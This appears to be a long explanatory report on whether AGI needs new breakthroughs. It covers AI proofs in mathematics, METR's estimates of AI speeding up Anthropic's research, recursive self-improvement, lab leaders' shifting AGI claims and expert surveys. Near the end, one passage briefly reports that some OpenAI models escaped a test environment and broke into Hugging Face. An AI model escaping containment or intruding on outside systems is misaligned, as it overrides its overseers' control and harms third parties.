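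The proof solves a problem that people had posed, but it probably contains new methods. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Brian Conrey, a specialist in the problem, doubted that any human had come close to finding this proof. However, mathematicians are still working out what its new ideas are, and it is hard to say how many came from Alpöge. A person may also have solved the problem by a different route. On the same day, news came out of an unfinished 900-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI.

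An earlier result is clearer evidence that Claude can find new methods. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question about the zeta function. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that this question had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Claude also offered to write a paper on the findings, so it could to some extent recognize that an unplanned result was worth pursuing.

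OpenAI's models produced several of the year's other major results. Understanding AI reports that in May one of them resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about moving fluids. Mathematicians had posed both problems long before. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. The release shows how quickly AI can now produce mathematics, but not how many of the results needed a new method.

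None of these famous problems required a new question, so solving them does not pass Hassabis's test. But the results make it hard to argue that language models can only recombine known solutions. The test is much stricter than most definitions of AGI. Very few people could have discovered relativity, so a system could equal the median adult at nearly everything and still fail.

### Why good questions are hard to train for

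Developers can train a model to prove theorems because a computer can check a proof in hours or days. It may take much longer to find out whether a new concept is useful. In his interview *Terence Tao*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. Copernicus assumed that the orbits were circles, and his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one, which had the Earth at the centre. A training program that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's model.

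Some astronomers kept working on the better idea anyway. Patel says we don't understand their reasons well enough to put them into words, let alone turn them into a reward. Even good scientific taste is unreliable. Johannes Kepler, who later discovered that planets move in ellipses, first thought that the gaps between their orbits matched the five regular solids, which include the cube. He found this theory beautiful, but it was wrong.

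Inventing a game like Go might be easier to automate. A program could generate thousands of sets of rules, have AI players try each one, and keep the games in which players continue to improve with practice. But it could not quickly test whether people would still enjoy the game in a thousand years. Solving well-defined problems with checkable answers is now mostly an engineering problem. Choosing concepts whose value takes decades to show probably needs a breakthrough, because nobody has a training signal for it.

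### How a missing idea could become an engineering problem

An AI system that can find new methods in mathematics may also be able to find them in AI research. If so, obstacles that need a breakthrough could become a matter of computing power and time. For example, if developers needed a new method for continual learning, a company with AI systems as good at research as the best people could run thousands of copies day and night to look for one.

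OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations shows what research done by AI might look like. According to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years, in less than four days.

The argument that AI will do the remaining research assumes that AI can supply original ideas about AI, that experiments will not slow the work down, that success in mathematics carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, and that research does not get harder faster than the AI researchers get better. Without these assumptions, building the AI researcher is itself one of the unsolved problems. Even if they hold, nobody can say in advance how much computing power a particular breakthrough will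 take.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best measurements come from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its November 2026 report. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

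METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and its own earlier research supports that judgement. In a trial in early 2025, described by IBM, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them 20% faster.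 Models have improved too much since then for the slowdown to be a guide, but people may still be just as bad at judging their own speed.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to estimate the effect from code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's output, although others at METR disagree. A standard economic formula shows how such an estimate works:

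$$R=C^{a}N^{1-a}$$

R is the researcher's output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments, and a is the importance of code. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8 to the power a. That factor is 2.8 if coding was half the job, 2 if it was a third, and 1.5 if it was a fifth.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project instead needed a fixed amount of both, and each used to take half the time, instantaneous coding would let a researcher finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. A reply to Kwa's post points out that an eightfold increase in code does not fit this stricter model. It could still fit if much of the new code were longer than necessary or of little use. Another reply describes a team that now tests more product ideas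 but finds good ones about as often as before.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR says that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. The index also gives little information about the obstacles that need new ideas, since Anthropic could double its pace on easily checked tasks without getting any closer to a model that learns a trade from one user.

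### Whether experiments or ideas are the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and training takes time and chips even if the programming takes none. The effect on the total speed is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

where p is the share of a project's time that AI can shorten and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If waiting for experiments takes 40% of the time, making everything else 12 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 2.2. Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 2.5. The employees' estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of about 2 could therefore both be roughly right.

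The limit on computing power is less strict than it looks, because AI can also help researchers choose better experiments or run them on smaller models. METR found no evidence that a shortage of data, better algorithms or computing power for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

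Ideas may turn out to be scarcer than experiments. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier and good ideas more valuable, but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". This is consistent with McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, which is that AI speeds up Anthropic's research but cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

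The results in mathematics are a reason to doubt that ideas will remain scarce, and they came sooner than experts expected. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Tao had suggested only a month before the Riemann proof that people and AI might manage it together by 2050.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis is of limited use outside abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Patel put a similar objection to Dario Amodei in February 2026, and Amodei disagreed. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises him as saying that models already generalise well from checkable tasks to others. Mowshowitz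 mostly agrees, but adds that they do less well on tasks nobody can check.

AI research falls partly into both groups. A researcher who wants to make a model more efficient can train a small version and measure its loss within hours, which is nearly as convenient as checking a proof. Continual learning is harder to test, because a fair trial might require teaching a model a new job over several months and then checking that it had kept its old skills. If Khurram Javed is right that such a model has to learn continually from the start of its training, each serious attempt would also require a new foundation model. Automated researchers could still try many ideas on small networks, but some methods that work on small networks fail on large ones.

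The argument is therefore strongest for the obstacles that already looked most like engineering problems, such as efficiency and reliability on checkable tasks. It is weaker for continual learning, and weakest for judgement, where researchers do not agree on what counts as a good result.

### Whether the speedup would feed on itself

Better AI could speed up the research that produces even better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The outcome depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next generation takes 1.5 times as much research to build. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months, and the total time for all later generations has a limit:

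$$12+9+6.75+\dots=\frac{12}{1-0.75}=48\ \text{months}$$

Taken literally, this means infinitely many generations within four years. But if each generation needed three times as much research as the last, successive generations would take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow even though the researchers kept getting faster.

Genewein and colleagues call this kind of runaway growth hyperbolic and point out that in natural, finite systems something typically slows it long before it becomes infinite. For AI, that could be a shortage of chips or electricity, but nobody knows when such limits would take effect. We cannot tell from one doubling of the pace at Anthropic which of the two sequences we are in.

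### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer forecast

Patel had long been sceptical of forecasts that AGI would arrive soon, because models do not learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

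Patel gives two main reasons. The first is that AI has improved very quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers, which he thinks has implications for AI research. The second is METR's finding, which he cites as evidence that the acceleration has begun. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeats his earlier complaint that models still lack basic learning abilities, and says it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he now thinks AI can speed up AI research despite these gaps, and that the research will then close them.

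Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from November 27, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but his standard is stricter than Patel's because it presumably includes physical work.

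On Patel's podcast in 2025, Erdil argued that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers, so a sudden abundance of AI researchers would not speed it up enormously. He also expected the missing abilities to arrive one after another as computing power grew. METR's finding counts against a strong version of his argument, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. But his argument easily allows for a doubling. Compressing ten years of progress into one would require research to go ten times as fast, which is five times the speedup METR measured.

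## What lab leaders have said about the remaining obstacles

Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders depend partly on what company leaders say about how close AGI is. Those leaders contradict one another, and some contradict themselves. Some of these contradictions are only apparent, because the leaders were using different definitions of AGI.

### Who has called AGI an engineering problem

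Pennachin and Goertzel called AGI "merely an engineering problem" in the mid-2000s, but the leaders of today's largest AI companies have usually made weaker claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to that view in January 2025, when he wrote in a blog post that Futurism quotes that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This implies that only the work of building it remains, but Altman didn't list the remaining steps or say which traditional understanding he meant.

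Around the same time, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He said that each of the five levels OpenAI used to track its progress would count as AGI to some people. The levels run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, so a company could know how to reach one level but not the next. Later that month, rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Altman denied them and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold, Fortune (2025) reported. His denial is consistent with the blog post, since a company can know how to build AGI before it has built it.

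In late 2024 Altman had also said that AGI was "achievable with current hardware". Tangermann called this claim largely meaningless in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is “Achievable With Current Hardware”*. The claim does rule out the need for a new kind of chip, but AGI could still require a missing algorithm, which might run well on existing chips.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also came close in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that almost any mathematically sound idea in deep learning now gives fairly good results, though some need more engineering and computing power than others. But when he described the route to AGI, he said OpenAI still had to "do the further science and research".

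### Altman on breakthroughs and new architectures

In early 2026 Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI or come very close. A few days later he called this a spiritual statement, not a literal one, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He said AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one.

That answer implies several obstacles of the middle grade in Khoja and Hiscott's three. It is hard to reconcile with the blog post, because a breakthrough is a method that nobody has yet. A stricter definition of AGI could explain the change, but Altman didn't say he had adopted one. Perhaps he meant in 2025 that OpenAI had found a reliable direction and would discover the missing methods on the way. If so, he was making a forecast about research, which may have been reasonable.

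In March 2026 he went further and bet that "there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to be as big an improvement as the transformer was over LSTMs, an earlier kind of network that processed text one word at a time, which would make it a paradigm shift. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took the remark as an admission that AGI depends on such a discovery.

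Asked which undervalued area of AI might suddenly take off, Altman replied that people should look for a new architecture now that models were smart enough to help. He did not say that AGI requires one. A better architecture could exist without being necessary for AGI, just as the jet engine transformed air travel but was not necessary for flight. Still, the remark is evidence that Altman did not think the basic design of language models was finished.

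### Whether AGI has already arrived

Altman has also given several answers on whether AGI exists. In December 2024 he predicted that it would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasts this prediction with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity". A year later Altman suggested that AGI had already gone "whooshing by", according to Windows Central. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, he described the result as AGI speeding up research, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to ‘increase efforts on developing personal AGI’*.

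By July, Altman was again describing AGI as still to come. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. He also admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress. In *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, published by TIME on August 26, Altman told Heath (2026) that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year.

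A change of definition explains most of this. In December 2025 Altman was using the word AGI loosely, and complained that nobody had ever defined it. TIME's article used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most paid work. A model can settle a conjecture in geometry long before it can do that.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI's next model, Astra, to be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae points out that this was an internal estimate and that nobody has a scale to measure this.

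In April, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He defined AGI as an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though with uneven skill. He expected one within a couple of years.

These percentages are little help in estimating how much time is left, because the last fifth may contain the hardest problem, such as getting a system to retain what it learns from experience.

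Brockman made his strongest claim in the April interview with Kantrowitz, when he said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the long-debated question of how far text models could go and whether they could form a real idea of how the world works. He said the technology was "going to go to AGI". LeCun, who is building world models instead, would disagree.

Brockman was also defending a business decision, since OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, to save computing power for its GPT models. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one approach, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes". OpenAI continued some of the Sora research for robotics, which Brockman said was still partly a research problem, so his claim is best understood as being about work done on a computer.

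### The Astra announcement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, in its largest training run so far. Brockman told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and he ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era".

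Brockman's other remarks were more careful. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge for themselves.

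Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects the announcement with the charter's definition, but OpenAI did not show that Astra meets it. The company published high scores in mathematics, hacking and computer use. As Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes, it left out GDPval, its own test of tasks from 44 occupations, which comes closer to the charter's definition than its other tests do. Even a high GDPval score would not have shown that Astra meets the definition, because GDPval sets single tasks and real jobs last for months. The omission does not show that Astra did badly, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the launch whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

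Two days earlier, Altman had appeared on the Sources podcast, in the episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Asked about AGI, he said it was a very poorly defined term at best, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. In August 2025 he had told CNBC, more mildly, that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'*, 2025).

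Altman and Brockman agree that the term is vague, but they differed that week over whether to use it to launch a product. Altman's remark is harder to reconcile with his own forecast, which TIME had published six days before the podcast, because a deadline for AGI means little if AGI has no clear meaning. Altman could reply that he had predicted only what OpenAI would call AGI, but then OpenAI would decide whether he was right. By December 5, OpenAI had less than four weeks left to meet the deadline, and no outside test can determine whether it does.

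In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that whether memory sits in the weights is a detail, as is whether the system is a transformer. He cares about whether the system behaves like something that learns from its user and adapts. He said that people in the field had thought two years earlier that this would take extremely long contexts, but letting models write notes had worked surprisingly well.

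Notes may be enough for facts and preferences, but nobody has shown that an AI system can learn a skill such as negotiation from them, so Brockman's answer may leave out the hardest part. He thinks progress looks smooth from a distance but consists of paradigm shifts up close, and he expects the same of memory, so he wasn't saying that only engineering remained.

### Hassabis and the one or two missing breakthroughs

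Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more specific about what is missing. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that AGI may need "one or two big innovations". He also said Google DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and he bets that AGI will need both. He sets a strict standard, wanting an AGI to perform consistently across all cognitive tasks. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and inventing new hypotheses among the missing abilities. Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 his list still included memory, reasoning and consistency, along with continual learning.

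His estimates for when AGI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. In January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away (2028 to 2030). In December 2025 he said it could still be five to ten years away (roughly 2030 to 2035). In May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and in October he said two to three years (2028 or 2029). Tom's Guide describes his estimates as increasingly aggressive, which is true of those he gave over 2026, but the latest is within the range he gave in January 2025.

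One way to estimate when an undiscovered breakthrough will arrive, which critics doubt anyone can do, is to look at how often similar ones occur. If breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models come at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%, and the chance of at least two is about 44%. Hassabis's forecast would then be fairly likely to hold if AGI needs one breakthrough, but its odds would be close to even if AGI needs two. Both figures are on the high side, because a new method helps only if it solves the right problem.

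### Amodei, Huang and Musk

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has relied more on trends. In a November 2024 interview, quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, he said that if you "eyeball the rate" at which abilities are increasing, it makes you think we will get there by 2026 or 2027. He prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. That is a higher standard than Competent AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

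Amodei described where a line on a chart would lead if it continued, which is weaker than a prediction. He also didn't name any obstacles in this argument. Extending a trend works well for abilities that are already improving steadily, but we can't infer from test scores whether anyone will find a way for models to retain what they learn.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here. Jacobs (2026) reports in *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in March 2026 when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered "I think it's now", but pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He imagined an agent creating an app that became hugely popular for a few months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia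 at zero. An AI could therefore meet this definition with one lucky product, even if it couldn't run a lasting company.

In August 2026 Jensen Huang said on an earnings call that AGI had arrived "for many tasks" and that such milestones were now "kind of senseless", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter, and he may be right*. He would rather ask whether AI does useful work and produces profitable tokens. His claim about AGI is much weaker than it sounds, because AI could match people at many tasks and still fail at many others.

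In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, defined AGI more strictly, as AI smarter than the smartest human, and said it would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. In March 2026 Marcus cited Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a Meta model as signs that insiders were losing faith in scaling. But neither is a statement about AGI, and a company can organise itself badly or release a model late for many reasons, even if scaling works.

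### Forecasts that have fallen due

Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human within two years failed. That period ended in April 2026, a few weeks after the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Even allowing for the effect of the test harness, a system that smart should have scored far higher.

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September. That didn't happen across the industry by then, but the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic by spring 2026 suggests that he was right about the direction, though too optimistic about the date.

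In January 2025 Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produced. Programmers began to use agents widely, but none of the AI-written code changes that METR reviewed that August was ready to merge, so the forecast was at best partly right.

His forecasts about science have been much more accurate. In October 2025, on Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said that GPT-5 had given only glimpses of new science, but that GPT-6 might really be able to do it. He was right about mathematics. Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem the month Astra came out.

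In other sciences it is too early to say. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a candidate theory of quantum gravity in November, but a candidate theory has yet to be confirmed. The article also reports that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Altman also predicted in September 2025 that by 2030 AI would do things people cannot, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably met that standard four years early, although a mathematician guided the work and it came from Anthropic rather than Altman's company, OpenAI.

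OpenAI also promised an AI "research intern" in 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025). OpenAI has at best partly met the intern target. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told TIME that Astra could take an idea for an experiment, write it into OpenAI's code, run it and return the results, which sounds like an intern's work. But in October 2026 OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most research tasks that take people four to eight hours.

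Altman forecast AGI by the end of 2026, more than a year before the later deadline for an automated AI researcher. The two dates are compatible under the charter's definition of AGI, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still be unable to lead AI research.

These are only a handful of forecasts, but the more accurate ones were mostly about what the next models could do. Forecasts of when AI would take over people's work were too early. We would expect this, because lab leaders can test a model before its release but cannot see how well it will work in thousands of other workplaces.

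### What leaders stand to gain, and what they can see

Brockman knew far more than outsiders about what OpenAI's models could do, but he still misjudged how people would respond to them. He told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, seven months before its release, and that its importance was obvious to OpenAI from the first conversation. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT, and he did not expect it to be popular when it launched that November with the weaker GPT-3.5.

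Leaders also raise money on their forecasts. Fortune (2025) wrote in August that talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars. It also cited a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later. Forbes India's *Sam Altman* argues that Altman's predictions have to come true to justify OpenAI's valuation, which was $500 billion when the company was seeking another $100 billion. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so he doesn't gain from a higher valuation as most founders would, though his influence depends on the company's success. Huang's interest is simpler because Nvidia sells the chips. He wants people to judge AI by how many profitable tokens those chips produce.

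Financial incentives don't fully explain what lab leaders say about AGI. Before April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave it a financial reason to declare AGI, but it didn't. That reason had gone by September, when Brockman welcomed the AGI era. According to Siegler, AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use freely. This explanation fits the timing, but it doesn't show that Brockman was insincere.

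Leaders can also have political reasons for how they talk. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That aim may be admirable, but it is another reason to be cautious about his predictions of when AGI will arrive.

Admissions that something is missing, such as Altman's medium-sized breakthroughs or Hassabis's list, are harder to dismiss as salesmanship because they give investors a reason to doubt. So are actions that set the company back. In summer 2026 OpenAI paused work on a model that it expected to bring one of its biggest leaps in ability, after other models escaped a test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face. Altman told Axios (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that this called for caution. The pause is good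 evidence that OpenAI takes its models' abilities seriously, but it doesn't show whether the company knows how to add the abilities they lack.

The table gives the main statements in order of date. Where a leader gave no grade, the last column describes what the words imply.

| Person | Date | Definition of AGI | Obstacle named | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | Smarter than the smartest human | None | None; expected within two years |
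| Amodei | November 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | None | None; extrapolated to 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | None | Implies engineering |
| Altman | Early 2026 | Not stated | Not specified | Many "medium-sized breakthroughs" |
| Altman | March 2026 | Not stated | A better architecture, though he did not say AGI requires it | Paradigm shift |
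| Huang | March 2026 | Can build a $1 billion company, even briefly | Building a lasting company such as Nvidia | Already achieved |
| Brockman | April 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | Uneven ability | Engineering and further research |
| Altman | August 2026 | OpenAI's charter | Inventing new things, which he expected Astra to do | None; expected by the end of 2026 |
| Chen | August 2026 | Probably OpenAI's charter | None | None; about 80% of the way |
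| Huang | August 2026 | Judged task by task | None | Already achieved "for many tasks" |
| Altman | September 1, 2026 | "Very poorly defined" | None | None |
| Brockman | September 3, 2026 | A "gray, fuzzy thing" | Memory, whose form he called a detail | Personally thinks AGI is here; expects more paradigm shifts |
| Hassabis | April to October 2026 | Consistent across all cognitive tasks | Continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs (undated remark) |

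## What surveys and interviews of experts show

Lab leaders speak for companies with billions of dollars at stake, so it helps to compare their views with those of the much larger group of people who study AI. In five studies published since the start of 2025, such people answered questions about AGI or something close to it. The studies differ in their participants and their definitions of AGI, and both differences affect the results.

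### Whether current methods are enough

The most quoted result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

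The question covered every current approach, not just language models, but it was only about scaling them. People often shorten the result to a claim that language models will not lead to AGI, but a researcher who expected AGI within five years from a language model with a new kind of memory could consistently have answered "very unlikely".

The answers are also old. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so respondents had seen the first reasoning models at most, and GPT-6 Astra was well over a year away. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who answered the AGI questions, not of all 475 respondents.

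Another of the survey's results now looks dated. Nearly 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules, as a logic solver does. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude, a neural network, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Supporters of the estimate can still cite the symbolic program that checked the proof, although that program did not find the argument.

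According to The Decoder, the panel said that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continually and lacked a structured memory for particular events. Some of these criticisms have held up better than others. Models can now complete far longer software tasks than they could then, but learning a substantial new skill after training remains an unsolved problem.

The nearest thing to an update is a survey of 103 researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026, a month after Astra's release. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that were not peer-reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. On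 that definition, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% think a breakthrough is necessary for superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human experts.

The two surveys don't show that doubt fell from 76% to 52%, because their questions and respondents differed. The later sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 43% to 62%.

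Of the same 103 respondents, 23 said that AGI already exists, 25 expected it within two years and 20 expected it in three to five. In total, 68 people thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, while 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have belonged to both and did not see the need for a breakthrough as a reason to expect a long wait.

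### A clear path or major obstacles

Unlike either of these results, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) separates people at frontier labs from everyone else. It is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, about automated AI research rather than AGI itself. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

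The researchers invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. To widen the range of opinion, they asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Still, people who agree to spend an hour on this subject have probably thought about it more than most AI researchers.

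The interviewers asked whether there was already a fairly clear, continuous path to AI systems that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, or whether large obstacles stood in the way. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path of incremental improvements. The academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that would require new concepts. People who had left the labs had mixed views.

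Field identified the interview themes alone, and no second person checked them. To sort participants by position, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and let it answer "unsure". The groups had seven and nine participants, so sorting two or three transcripts differently would noticeably change the pattern.

Affiliation also did not determine the experts' views. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which the professor described as largely a huge search through the settings used to train a model. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking. Fifteen of the 25, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished thinking of research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected thinking of them to be harder. Two thought that AI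 could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part would be picking out the good ones.

Both sides have since gained some support. METR estimates that Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, so AI now contributes meaningfully to frontier models, as the lab researchers expected. But the sceptics doubted that AI could make the most important contributions on its own, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that it still could not.

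### When experts expect AGI

The largest survey that gives a date comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeated its questions since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

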